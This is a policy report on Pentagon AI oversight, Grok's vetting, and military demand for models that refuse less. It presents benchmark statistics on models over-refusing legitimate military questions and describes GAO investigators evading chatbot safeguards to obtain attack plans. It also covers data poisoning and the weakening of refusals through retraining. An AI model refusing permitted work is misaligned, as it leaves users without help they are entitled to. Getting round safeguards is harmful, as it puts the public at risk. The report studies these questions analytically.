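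The shortage has disrupted the division's council, where different parts of the department discuss problems with responsible AI. The council didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that officials blamed other work, including writing guidance for generative AI. The people on the council would have to apply that guidance. Four parts of the department told GAO that during the gap they had run into problems that more collaboration could have eased.

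In 2022 the department also planned 64 tasks to put its principles into practice, and 29 were unfinished in April 2026. Meanwhile, it has changed what the principles mean. According to GAO, responsible AI under the January strategy includes using models whose suppliers don't restrict lawful military uses.

The department agreed with GAO's recommendations to give the council a formal charter and address the staff shortage. It hadn't done either by 22 October, but that was only eight days after GAO published its report. More worryingly, the department agreed to address the shortage while expecting not to hire anyone.

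### What Congress and the White House have ordered

By contrast, Section 1533 of the fiscal 2026 defense authorization act requires the department to create a team, led by its Chief Digital and AI Officer, to write a standard framework for assessing the AI models the department uses. The framework must cover performance standards, testing procedures, documentation and compliance with ethical principles. The team must also set levels of assessment according to the risk of each use and design a process for approving uses. This is close to the use-by-use approval that would suit frontier models best.

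Congress left the hardest decisions to the department, though. Basumallik and colleagues note that it set no minimum performance level and didn't define terms such as "ultimate use case-based risk". They think this is partly reasonable, because a threshold written into law could soon be outdated and hard to change. But a team under pressure to approve models quickly could comply with the law by writing a weak standard.

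The act requires the department to assess only "major" AI systems, defined as those with at least 500 users a year. User count is an odd way to identify risk, because an email assistant with 50,000 users would need an assessment but a tool that ranked targets for 40 officers might not. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that Congress ask how the department plans to assess systems with fewer users.

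Section 1535 creates an AI Futures Steering Committee, co-chaired by the Deputy Secretary of Defense and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. It must write policy for evaluating and limiting the risks of advanced AI, including systems that approach artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities). The committee could bring the labs' concerns about misalignment to the department's most senior leaders. But it has no staff or budget of its own, and Congress only requires it to meet once every three months.

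Another provision, section 1513, requires a security framework for AI that covers data poisoning, tampering and insider threats. When the department applies the framework to contractors, it has to weigh the harm of slowing AI down against the benefit of reducing the risks. Basumallik and colleagues doubt that the department will weigh the two equally, because Hegseth's strategy emphasized speed so heavily.

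NSPM-11 added its 120-day deadline for standard test methods and its call for an AI test range. There is little public evidence of progress on any of this:

| Due | Task | Ordered by | Public status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 April 2026 | Set up the AI Futures Steering Committee | Congress | Unconfirmed at the end of June |
| 1 June 2026 | Set up the model assessment team | Congress | Unconfirmed |
| July 2026 | First demonstrations of the department's priority AI projects | The department | Missed |
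| About 3 October 2026 | Submit standard test methods | White House | Unconfirmed |
| 31 January 2027 | Steering Committee reports to Congress | Congress | Not yet due |
| 1 June 2027 | Finish the assessment framework | Congress | Not yet due |
| 1 January 2028 | Finish assessing major AI systems | Congress | Not yet due |

The department may have met the unconfirmed deadlines, since it doesn't have to announce publicly that it has set up a committee or a team. But it must brief the defense committees on the assessment team's main milestones, and Senator Jim Banks asked Hegseth in March for a briefing on the Steering Committee, so some members of Congress may know more than the public does.

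The order of these deadlines is a problem even if the department meets them all. NSPM-11 gave officials the same 120 days to update their purchasing processes for "the rapid onboarding of the most advanced AI models", so the department is supposed to have a faster way to buy models about eight months before it finishes its framework for judging them. A lab that released a new model every two months would release about a dozen between the act's passage in December 2025 and the January 2028 deadline for the first assessments.

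It is also unclear who would do the testing. Kane and Chaudhry object that NSPM-11 names no office responsible for assurance and provides no money for it. The gap is narrower than they suggest, because the memorandum assigns particular officials to write test methods. But someone also has to run the tests on every new model, and the White House didn't say who. Don Bacon, a Republican congressman from Nebraska, had complained of a similar problem at a May 2025 hearing on the Pentagon's AI, saying that the department often had "too little clarity in who is responsible for what".

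Congress could settle some of these questions in the fiscal 2027 defense act. By July, drafts of the act included the Senate's proposed testing rules for autonomous weapons and provisions on AI procurement. GAO has also asked Congress to order the department to specify which organizations are responsible for which AI activities, a step GAO had already recommended.

### How much delay is testing worth?

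Soldiers can die while a useful system waits for approval, which gives Hegseth a serious argument for moving quickly. Suppose a new model warns convoys of ambushes and would save one life every two weeks. If the Army tested it for eight weeks first, four people would die whom the model could have saved. Suppose also that the model has a 10% chance of containing a fault that would kill 30 people before anyone noticed it in use, and that the tests would certainly find it. Testing would then save three lives on average, fewer than the four lost to the delay, so the Army should field the model immediately.

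These figures are invented, but they show what the argument depends on. If b is the number of lives the model saves per week, w the weeks of delay, p the chance of a serious fault that testing would catch, and D the deaths that fault would cause, then testing first is better when

p × D > b × w.

If testers could do the same work in four weeks instead of eight, the delay would lead to only two deaths, and the Army should test first. The answer also depends on what the model is used for. A model that edits memos would save or endanger few lives, so a short check is enough. A model that ranks targets could have a much larger D, because one fault might affect hundreds of strikes. In peacetime b is often close to zero, since nobody is ambushing the convoys, and the department has time to test thoroughly. A single 30-day target for every use doesn't account for these differences.

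The department's older procedures were also designed for equipment that changes slowly. If a missile stays in service for twenty years, a year of testing is a small part of its life. If testing a model takes six months and the lab replaces it every two months, troops will always use a model about three versions old, possibly with faults the lab has already fixed. Kane and Chaudhry accept much of this. They call the removal of non-statutory barriers "long overdue" and consider it obsolete to test a generative model once and then use it indefinitely. They object that the department removed the old system without building a new one.

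Supporters of speed can add that real use reveals faults that tests miss. If a model makes a dangerous error once in 100,000 uses, a test of 299 trials has about a 0.3% chance of revealing it. If each of the 1.7 million people who have used the department's generative AI platform used that model once, the error would appear about 17 times. No test program could imitate that variety of users and tasks.

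However, this works only if users notice the error and somebody collects their reports. The monitoring answers in GAO's survey are therefore more troubling than the misaligned requirements. A department that tests less before fielding needs to monitor more closely afterwards, and officials on three of ten projects didn't know whether anyone would. Users can correct an invented figure in a memo the next day, but some errors, such as a strike on the wrong building, do irreversible damage before anyone can report them.

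Kane and Chaudhry also make an argument that should appeal to people who care only about military power. If nobody has mapped how a model fails, they argue, its users will learn to distrust it and work around it. A rushed model could then reach every brigade and still change very little. They also argue that a military gains more from using a technology widely than from having it first, which makes losing users' trust especially damaging.

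The platform's popularity suggests that light testing hasn't put people off. But most users probably rely on it for office work, where mistakes do little harm. Users can also trust it too much and then too little. A supply sergeant might accept every plan until one sends his trucks to a bridge that doesn't exist, and then reject all of them. Testing could prevent both mistakes by showing him which plans he needs to check. Owen Daniels, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Military Times that "Responsible AI should be considered the same as operationally effective AI."

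The department also has more models to test now. Kane and Chaudhry write that it went from one supplier to eight on its most highly classified networks in May 2026 without expanding its evaluation facilities, workforce or legal staff to match. On 21 September the Democratic senators Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons wrote that recent events had made them more concerned that agencies were putting rapid adoption and "experimentation" ahead of effective governance.

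Faster testing would meet many of the concerns on both sides, and GAO has already given the department detailed advice on how to do it. In December 2025 GAO compared the Pentagon's test policies for weapons with the practices of leading companies that bring complex products to market quickly. Those companies involve testers early, test repeatedly during development, use digital models of their products and keep asking users for feedback. MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies* reports that these practices were largely missing from the policies that govern most of the department's weapons spending, though they appeared more often in its policies for software and urgent purchases. The department agreed fully with seven of GAO's thirteen recommendations and partly with five. Eight months later, according to the August letter from Senator Warren's office, neither the department nor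 the services had addressed any of them.

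## How was xAI's Grok vetted for military use?

By August 2026 the Department of Defense had accredited Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, as secure enough to handle sensitive unclassified data. The department hasn't published any test of how Grok behaves, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone ran one before clearing it for use. It has published just as little about the behavior of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Officials in several agencies had reportedly raised concerns about Grok's safety and security, and the department hasn't publicly explained how it dealt with those concerns.

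### The July 2025 award

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office announced awards to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and xAI announced its own, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* (2025). Each was worth up to $200 million, but that ceiling doesn't show what the department spent. The companies were to develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a series of tasks with little help. DefenseScoop's *Hegseth asked to defend Pentagon's 'uniquely troubling' deal with Musk-owned xAI* reports that nobody had posted public contracting records by September.

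The timing drew attention because Grok had posted antisemitic messages on Musk's social network X the week before, praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted the posts and apologized, according to The Deep Dive's *Pentagon Awards $200M AI Contract to Musk's xAI*.

A week later, NBC News's *Musk's xAI was a late addition to the Pentagon's set* (2025) reported that the plan had not included Grok as recently as March. Glenn Parham, a former technical lead at the Chief Digital and AI Office, said that nobody there had held discussions with X or xAI before he left in March, according to The Deep Dive's *Elon Musk's xAI Wins Classified Pentagon Access*. A former contracting official told NBC that the award "came out of nowhere". Parham's account is firsthand, but it doesn't cover the four months between his departure and the announcement.

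Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 10 September, according to her office's *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract* (2025). She asked whether officials had discussed the contract with Musk while he worked for the government, what xAI would do, how the department would use Grok, and who would answer for any failures. She requested replies by 24 September. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop only that the department responds directly to members of Congress. The department may have answered her privately, but no public reply is known.

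### From announcement to launch

GenAI.mil, the Department of War's unclassified AI platform, opened on 9 December 2025 with Google's Gemini as its only model. On 22 December the department announced an agreement to add Grok in early 2026. It also promised users "real-time global insights" from X (*The War Department to Expand AI Arsenal on GenAI.mil With xAI*).

Within weeks Grok was in another scandal because its image generator had produced sexualized pictures of real women and children without their consent. Researchers put the total at more than three million sexual images, including over 23,000 of children, according to a New York Times report that Warren later cited. BGR's *The Pentagon Is Integrating Elon Musk's Grok AI Days After Huge Controversy* lists the EU, Britain, India and Brazil among the jurisdictions that responded, with measures ranging from public criticism to outright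 bans.

On 12 January 2026, with the scandal still growing, Hegseth said in a speech at SpaceX that Grok would "go live later this month", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. It took more than seven months, and the department hasn't explained the delay. Security accreditation doesn't seem to be the cause, because the department had already described xAI's products as "newly IL5-certified" in December 2025, meaning they met Impact Level 5, its security standard for sensitive unclassified data.

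Six Democratic senators, including Jon Ossoff and Chris Van Hollen, wrote to Hegseth on 9 February. In the letter, published by Senator Ossoff's office (2026), they asked whether the department had reviewed Grok's earlier incidents before the speech, and whether it had compared Grok with other models. They also asked whether X, SpaceX or anyone else could see what military users typed. SpaceX, an existing defense contractor, had just announced that it was acquiring xAI. The senators set a deadline of 2 March, and again there is no known public reply.

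Two weeks later, Axios reported that xAI had agreed to let the military use Grok on classified systems. Until then, Claude had been the only such model available on them. Anews' *Pentagon, Musk's xAI reach agreement to use Grok in classified systems* (2026), which relays the report, says that xAI accepted "all lawful use" of its model, a condition Anthropic had refused. Anews also says that Grok was already available on unclassified systems. That appears to be wrong, at least for GenAI.mil, because a Pentagon spokesman said later the same week that he looked forward to deploying Grok there.

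Warren wrote again on 15 March, after the Wall Street Journal had reported on the government's own reviews of Grok. Her letter (Senator Warren's office, 2026) contains ten questions, with answers due by 30 March. She requested the classified agreement and the department's communications with Musk and xAI. She also asked what would stop Grok from leaking secrets or contributing to mistaken targeting decisions, and whether xAI had to fix the problems reviewers had found. Her last question was whether the department had conducted any test and evaluation of Grok. No public answer to this letter is known either.

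The department confirmed the classified work on 1 May, when it announced agreements covering its two highest Impact Levels, 6 and 7. *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals* (Noury, 2026) lists seven companies, including SpaceX. It is unclear whether troops have used Grok on networks at those levels.

Grok finally became available on GenAI.mil on 31 August, the same day as ChatGPT. SpaceX supplies it as Starshield AI's Grok for Government. In its launch announcement, the Department of War suggested that staff use it for jobs such as market research and supply chain management. The announcement did not mention the live feed from X, so users may not have it.

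### What did government reviewers find?

Most of what is known about the reviews comes from *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot* (The Wall Street Journal, 27 February 2026). Its reporters relied heavily on unnamed people familiar with the work, and none of the reviews is public.

| Reviewer | When | Reported finding |
|---|---|---|
| Chief Digital and AI Office | Under President Biden | Training data hard to trace, weak guardrails, too little red-teaming by xAI |
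| National Security Agency | November 2024 | Security concerns that other models, including Claude, didn't raise |
| General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for civilian agencies | By February 2026 | A "tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations" |
| The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division | Before mid-February 2026 | Safety problems, and doubts that Grok met government ethics standards |
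| Unnamed people who reviewed Grok in government | "Recent" in February 2026 | More susceptible than other models to data poisoning |

These reviews differ in how much they reveal about the product that troops now use. The National Security Agency did its classified review 21 months before the GenAI.mil launch, and xAI has released several versions of Grok since that review. At the time, the review reportedly deterred parts of the Pentagon from using the model. The GSA finding is more recent and concerns the model's behavior. "Unsafe compliance" presumably means carrying out requests that a model should decline, and an "unguarded configuration" is probably the model without extra filters around it. Whether the finding applies to the military version depends partly on which filters the department and SpaceX have added, and they haven't said.

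**Data poisoning** means slipping false or manipulated material into the data that a model relies on. An enemy who wanted an Army planning model to avoid a particular bridge could publish hundreds of posts claiming that the bridge had collapsed, then wait for a lab to train its next model on them. The Chief Digital and AI Office had found Grok's training data hard to trace, which makes poisoning harder to check for, because testers can't look for planted material if they don't know where the data came from. A live feed from X would create a related problem, since one convincing false post could mislead the model within minutes, without retraining.

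Testers can measure at least the second kind of weakness fairly easily. They could give Grok and a rival the same 300 briefings, each with one false document added, and count how often each model repeated the false claim. If one model repeated it 30% of the time and the other 20%, the test would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The government reviewers may have done something similar, but the Journal doesn't report who ran the tests, how many trials they used or how much worse Grok did than its rivals.

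Not every finding was negative. Officials concluded that Grok was good at imitating an adversary, which is useful in war games.

Matthew Johnson, who led the Responsible AI Division, stepped down about two weeks before the Journal's article. People familiar with the matter said he left partly because he felt safety and governance had become an afterthought. His team, which had filled only three of its ten posts by that month, had sent its memos about Grok up the chain of command. Johnson didn't confirm the account. He referred the Journal to a LinkedIn post in which he praised his team and wrote that it was "continually faced with impossible situations".

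In *Warren Raises Questions About Pentagon Granting Classified Access to Elon Musk's Grok* (2026), Warren's office described Johnson's memos as "receiving little to no attention", which goes a little further than the evidence. The Journal reported that Johnson sent the memos to his superiors, but not what they did with them.

The department's reply to the Journal didn't address the findings. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, called xAI one of "America's national champion frontier AI companies" and said the department was excited to have it. The GSA had been told to put xAI's logo on its testing platform even though Grok wasn't available there. A GSA official said the agency had rigorously evaluated xAI's models and followed its procedures. Musk and xAI did not respond.

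### Which checks did the rules require?

Few published rules required anyone to test Grok's behavior before troops could use it.

| Step | Main check required | What is publicly known |
|---|---|---|
| Award, July 2025 | Contracting review, but apparently no test of the model's behavior | No public record of how officials chose xAI |
| Unclassified network, August 2026 | Security accreditation at Impact Level 5 | The department says Grok has it |
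| Classified networks, agreement confirmed May 2026 | Security authorization at higher levels | An agreement exists, but not whether Grok has been authorized |
| Use by troops and staff | General duties under NSPM-11, plus Directive 3000.09 for weapons | No published evaluation |

Officials had a lot of freedom at the award stage. SecureWorld (2026), a trade publication, describes the four awards as prototype contracts, which let the government try out a product before deciding to depend on it. Congress requires operational tests of major programs, but a $200 million award is well below the usual cost threshold for a major program. DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent testing office, could have chosen to oversee Grok anyway, but there is no public sign that it did.

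In her last question in March, Warren asked about test and evaluation "as is typical in all other DoD acquisition contexts", but the department's detailed manual for testing AI excludes generative models. Her question therefore assumed more than the rules provide. An official could truthfully answer that Grok had not gone through the manual's tests and that this broke no rule.

Network authorization is stricter, but it doesn't test the model's answers. The department uses Impact Levels to ensure that its cloud services handle data safely, as Vincent (2026) explains in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*. Assessors might check who can log in, how the system encrypts data and whether one customer's files could leak to another. These checks matter, especially because hundreds of thousands of private Grok conversations turned up in Google results in 2025.

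The civilian government has a separate security program, FedRAMP. In October 2026, xAI was still seeking FedRAMP "High" authorization, with the Department of Agriculture as its sponsor, according to FedScoop's *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*.

The rules on military use changed while Grok was waiting to launch. President Trump signed NSPM-11 twelve weeks before Grok reached GenAI.mil. The memorandum required the department to adopt only reliable and controllable AI, but its deadline for standard test methods fell about a month after the launch. The department therefore launched Grok without an agreed way to check that it met the requirement. The department may have run its own tests, but its announcement didn't mention any.

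Congress has ordered assessments of major AI systems, which should eventually cover Grok. The threshold is 500 users, which Grok would reach if only 0.03% of the people on GenAI.mil tried it. But the assessments don't have to be finished until sixteen months after the launch.

### Favoritism, spare suppliers or a gap in the process?

Warren suspects that Musk's position helped xAI win the contract, and some facts support her. Musk had been a senior White House adviser, and xAI seems to have joined the plan late. In May 2025, Reuters' *Musk's DOGE expand Grok AI in US govt, raising concerns* reported that staff from his cost-cutting team, DOGE, had told Department of Homeland Security officials to use Grok, although the department hadn't approved it. In December 2025, the month the Pentagon announced that it would add Grok to its platform, Trump reportedly spent hours trying Grok with Musk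 in the Oval Office.

Favoritism is plausible, but none of this shows that anyone at the Pentagon chose xAI as a favor. Hürriyet Daily News' *Pentagon awards contracts to xAI, Google and OpenAI* points out that the award came after weeks of public feuding between Musk and Trump, which would be an odd time to reward Musk. xAI's contract also had the same ceiling as those of three rivals that had no such connection to the White House. The communications Warren requested could show whether Musk or people working for him lobbied for the deal.

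The department's own explanation is that it wants several suppliers. It wrote in August that adding Grok would help by "eliminating vendor lock", meaning dependence on one company. The argument is reasonable, but its strength depends on how many suppliers the department already has. Suppose each one has a 10% chance of becoming unavailable in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of having no supplier is then:

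- 10% with one supplier
- 1% with two
- 0.1% with three
- 0.01% with four

Adding a second supplier reduces the risk by nine percentage points, while adding a fourth reduces it by less than a tenth of a point. The argument is therefore strongest for the classified agreement in February, when the military had only Claude on those networks and was in a dispute with Anthropic. Grok added much less on GenAI.mil, where Gemini was already running and ChatGPT arrived the same day, and it added least to the original group of four awards.

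A backup supplier also has to be able to do the job. Gregory Allen of CSIS, who previously worked on the Pentagon's AI strategy, told the Journal in February that Grok and Claude were not "peers in performance right now" across everything the department needs. Models change quickly, so that judgment may no longer hold. But the military has reason to test a backup model carefully, because it would rely on that model in an emergency.

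The best-supported explanation is that the department mainly checks whether a model's hosting is secure and has no mandatory checkpoint where the model's bad behavior would stop a purchase. This explains how ChatGPT and Grok joined the platform on the same day with the same accreditation despite such different records. It also explains why the Responsible AI Division's warnings didn't block anything, since the division could write memos but apparently couldn't withhold approval. The Department of War likewise relies on hosting security when it says on its AI website that Impact Level 5 certification makes the tools "secure for operational use".

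The National Security Agency's concerns complicate this explanation because they were about security, which the department does check. xAI may have fixed the problems by 2026, moving Grok to a government cloud may have made them irrelevant, or somebody may have overruled the objections. The department could settle this by publishing an unclassified summary of each concern and how the department responded, which Warren has already requested.

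A gap in the vetting process and favoritism could both have contributed to the choice of Grok. If no test result can block a model, senior officials have more room to choose a supplier for its connections, contract terms or speed. That would also let them choose a good model for poor reasons.

### Is Grok a special case?

The evidence doesn't establish that the Pentagon vetted Grok less carefully than its competitors. Outsiders know about Grok's reviews because people inside the government criticized it to reporters. The National Security Agency examined several models in 2024, and its full findings on Grok and the others remain classified. Warren's press secretary told DefenseScoop in September 2025 that the senator had written to Hegseth only about xAI, so Hegseth had no letter from her to answer about OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

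The department has been no more open about the behavior of the other three models. It accredited ChatGPT at the same level as Grok without publishing any error rates. The department says on its website that grounding Gemini's answers in Google Search helps "ensure outputs are reliable" and "dramatically reduces" invented facts, but it gives no figures. Claude ran on classified networks for months, and the department hasn't published an evaluation of it either.

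The labs have differed in the safeguards they report. According to a report in The Verge cited by DefenseScoop, OpenAI and Anthropic said in 2025 that they had added safeguards because their models were approaching high-risk levels for biological or chemical weapons, while xAI had not mentioned any such protections. However, a company's own safeguards aren't evidence that the military tested them.

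The public scandals are also imperfect evidence of how the military product would behave. The "MechaHitler" posts came from an account on X and the sexualized pictures from an image generator, and the department didn't list image generation among the features of Grok for Government. A military version with different instructions might never produce either. But both episodes suggest that xAI released features without catching serious problems first, so a buyer has reason to do its own testing and repeat it after updates.

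No one has shown that Grok has caused a military error. On 28 October, House Democrats Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia wrote to Trump to ask how he and his staff use chatbots, and requested a briefing by 11 November. It isn't known whether the briefing took place. Their letter mentioned the strike on the Iranian school and an AI-assisted mistake in identifying a Chinese ship. The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026) notes that neither case establishes a role for Grok. It adds that Trump reportedly asked Grok how Venezuelans would react to the capture of President Nicolás Maduro, weeks before US forces seized him, but that there is no evidence the answer determined the operation. A White House official told Politico that the administration keeps all the records the law requires.

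Better evidence could come from inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal agencies. In September, Senators Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons wrote about the Pentagon's use of AI and asked for inspector general investigations into the school strike and the ship incident, with unrestricted access, according to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*. They didn't ask about Grok specifically. If investigators found out which models were involved and what tests each had passed, they could make the first real comparison between them.

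The department could also make that comparison itself. The evaluation harness it requested in March would run identical tests on any company's model. If the department used it to test Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini and published at least the unclassified scores, it would answer the six senators' question about how Grok compares.

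## Do military buyers want models that refuse less?

At least some military buyers want models that refuse less when the user is a soldier. In his January 2026 speech about adding Grok, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth complained about models that "won't allow you to fight wars". Albergotti (2026), in *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth jabs Anthropic over safety policies*, cites a person familiar with Hegseth's thinking as saying he meant Anthropic's models. A department official told Albergotti that the department would deploy only models "free from ideological constraints that limit lawful military applications".

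Those remarks were partly about contract terms, which are separate from what a model is trained to answer. A document that The Intercept obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit is more directly about refusals. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reported that the Pentagon had sought an OpenAI tool with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says it rejected this draft wording, and the department says no active contract contains it, according to *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals* (Udinmwen, 2026). The document is therefore evidence only of what some officials asked for.

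The department also wants labs to be careful about what they give everyone else. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, said in June that companies must be "careful and thoughtful" about models that people could use as weapons (Stassis, 2026, *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*). Officials would like a model that answers soldiers and refuses attackers, but a model usually can't tell whether a user is a soldier or an attacker.

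### Why a public model refuses a bomb-disposal technician

In safety training, a lab gives a model examples of dangerous requests paired with refusals. The model learns to refuse requests with similar wording or topics, including some harmless ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) explains that training on one request also shifts the model's answers to others, roughly in proportion to how similar the requests are to the model. When the researchers trained a small Qwen model this way, its probability of refusing an ordinary request reached about 10% in the early and middle phases of training.

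Suppose a bomb-disposal technician finds a homemade bomb under a road. He describes what he can see to a public model and asks what kind of trigger the bomb probably has and what might set it off. The model may well refuse, because the question looks like it came from somebody who wants to build a bomb. This is a false refusal, since the technician has a lawful purpose and urgently needs the answer. But a bomb-maker could send the same message and use the reply to choose a trigger that is harder to disarm, and if the lab trains the model to answer the technician, it will answer the bomb-maker too.

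The technician could explain who he is, but an impostor could give the same explanation, and explaining can even make a model more likely to refuse. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) found that four small open models refused significantly more often when users added claims of authority that the models couldn't verify. The effect was much weaker in German than in French. The study concerned criminal law. The researchers think military users probably face the same problem, but they didn't test this.

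The right policy depends on who is likely to be asking. Let p be the share of people asking a question who intend harm, B the benefit of answering an honest person, and H the harm of answering a malicious one. Answering does more good than harm when

(1 − p) × B > p × H.

Suppose a harmful answer does 1,000 times as much harm as a useful answer does good. If one in 200 people who ask a public chatbot about bomb triggers is malicious, there are only 199 useful answers for each harmful one, so the model should refuse. If one in 10,000 is malicious on a network reserved for bomb-disposal units, there are 9,999 useful answers for each harmful one, so the model should reply. The model can't work out the share of malicious users from the question, which is the same in both cases, but whoever runs the network can lower that share by controlling who logs in.

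### How often do models refuse military questions?

The highest published refusal figures come from EdgeRunner AI, which sells military models and so has a commercial interest in showing that public ones refuse too much. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) describes 221 questions that US Army veterans wrote without AI assistance. The questions' main author had spent 20 years in Special Forces. The veterans chose questions that were realistic, common and likely to be refused.

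The researchers put these questions to 31 public models. Software searched the replies for phrases such as "I can't", and another AI model judged whether each flagged reply was a refusal, a vague deflection or an admission of ignorance. Refusal rates ranged from 25.8% to 98.2%:

| Model | Answered | Refused | Vague, blank or lacking information |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% | 25.8% | 7.6% |
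| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6% | 33.5% | 19.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.4% | 54.6% | 3.0% |
| Grok 4 | 42.1% | 45.1% | 12.8% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 39.2% | 45.1% | 15.7% |
| GPT 5.2 | 4.2% | 95.2% | 0.6% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 1.8% | 98.2% | 0.0% |

A company's reputation is a poor predictor of how often its models refuse. Grok 4 refused exactly as often as Claude 4.5 Opus, although government reviewers had reportedly criticised Grok's guardrails as weak. Refusal rates also depend on a model's settings. Grok 4.1 Fast refused 41.6% of the questions when it answered immediately and 83.3% when it reasoned first.

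Independent researchers found far fewer refusals, mainly because they asked different questions. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. The researchers work at Virginia Tech and had some Navy funding. No model refused more than 1.7% of the questions, which the team had screened to exclude violent content. Terms such as "engage" and "hostile intent" still seemed to trigger some of the refusals. GPT-5 Mini refused none of these questions but 94.7% of the veterans' questions.

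*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked nine models to recommend military actions in 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945. Refusal rates ranged from 0.7% for a small Qwen model to 18.4% for GPT-5.4 Pro.

None of these studies estimates how often a public model would refuse a soldier in an ordinary week. If one question in 20 resembled the veterans' questions, a model that refused 95% of those and nothing else would refuse 4.75% of all questions. The real share of such questions is unknown, but the department could estimate it from its AI platform's logs.

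EdgeRunner's test also has weaknesses. The company keeps the veterans' questions private for security reasons, though it offers audits to military staff and civil servants. Three AI judges agreed with each other at least 98.6% of the time, but the researchers haven't yet measured the judges' accuracy against human labels. The test also counts a wrong answer as an answer. Wording affects refusal rates too. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 56.9% of the veterans' original questions but only 26.5% of the variations written by AI models.

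### What do fewer refusals cost?

FitzGerald and colleagues altered one of EdgeRunner's models, which is based on an open OpenAI model, to make it refuse less. It then answered 69.5% of the veterans' questions, up from 3.0%, while its scores on other military tasks fell by an average of only 2%.

Removing more refusals did much more damage. When the model answered 93% of the veterans' questions, its scores fell by an average of 14% on military tasks and 5.6% on general ones. Its score fell by 24% on questions about the C-130 transport aircraft and by 17% on a test of common misconceptions, but its cyber score fell by only 4%. The researchers found no major pattern in the new mistakes, and the model reasoned at the same length as before.

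For the bomb-disposal technician, a wrong answer could be worse than a refusal. If the model refuses, he knows to call a colleague, but he may act on a confident mistake about the trigger. An average loss of 2% might be acceptable for many jobs, though testers would have to measure it on the kind of question he asks. The researchers consider losses of 10% to 30% unacceptable. They recommend training military models without this kind of refusal from the start, and a company like theirs would hope to sell such models.

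They would keep many safeguards that don't interfere with a mission, and they give harassment and disclosing personal information as examples of what labs train models against.

### How much do refusals protect the public?

A November 2026 report from GAO, the congressional auditor, suggests that refusals don't reliably stop a determined person. GAO's investigators secretly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok that spring. Within 12 hours, all four had produced viable plans for attacks in the United States, according to AP's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*. Two of the plans were meant to cause mass casualties, and two were for attacks on the power grid.

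The safeguards on all four platforms responded with measures including refusals and account suspensions, but the investigators got around them. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reports that the investigators also used outside sources and their own experience to assemble the plans. GAO ran one test on each platform, too few to rank the companies or estimate how often such attempts would succeed. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* reports that experts confirmed the main methods would work, although some plans contained errors, such as roads in the wrong place.

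It is also unclear how much the chatbots helped. Anthropic questioned whether they gave the investigators any advantage over an ordinary web search, and GAO replied that measuring this was outside its scope. OpenAI later reran the requests behind 325 of ChatGPT's responses on its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, and reported more refusals, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks*. GAO's report didn't independently verify this result. Replaying old requests is also an easier test than a real attacker, who would reword a request after each refusal.

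Refusals are still useful if they slow an attacker down and give the company more chances to notice. If an attacker needs 300 suspicious prompts, and the company's monitors have a 1% chance of catching each one, independently of the others, they have a 95% chance of catching at least one. But the company also has to act in time. One company suspended an investigator's account only after the testing had ended.

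Someone planning an attack can often spend 12 hours rewording questions, but a technician standing near a bomb can't. A false refusal may therefore hinder the technician more than the same rule hinders a patient attacker. Labs still have reason to keep the rule for the public, because many people with a passing violent idea may give up after a refusal or two. But the Pentagon shouldn't treat a public model's refusals as strong protection against misuse by strangers or its own staff.

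### Ways to give soldiers answers

The military can reduce false refusals without asking a lab to change its public model. The main options carry different risks for everyone else:

| Approach | What changes | Risk beyond the military user |
|---|---|---|
| Verified users | Who can log in, and which filters around the model apply to them | Low, unless somebody steals or shares an account |
| Different instructions | The text telling the model whom it serves and what they may ask | Low, unless outsiders can imitate the text |
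| Separate version | The model's training, so that it refuses less | Moderate, because other safeguards may weaken and copies may leak |
| Model trained for the task | Most of the training, for a narrow set of jobs | Low for public models, but a leaked copy could be dangerous |

The natural first step is to relax filters for **verified users**. If the technician logs in with a military ID card, the operator can turn off, for his account only, the filter that blocks questions about explosives. In EdgeRunner's test, 12.8% of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's replies were blank. The researchers attribute these to filters outside the model, which they think would be relatively easy to remove for a military customer. But removing them wouldn't affect the 33.5% of questions that the model itself refused.

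**Different instructions** might reduce those refusals. An operator could tell the model that it serves a bomb-disposal unit and is allowed to explain how to make devices safe. This is easy to try and to reverse, but it needs testing because claims of authority in users' own messages increased refusals in the criminal-law study. Standing instructions from an operator might have a different effect, but if the model followed them too readily, an outsider could copy the wording.

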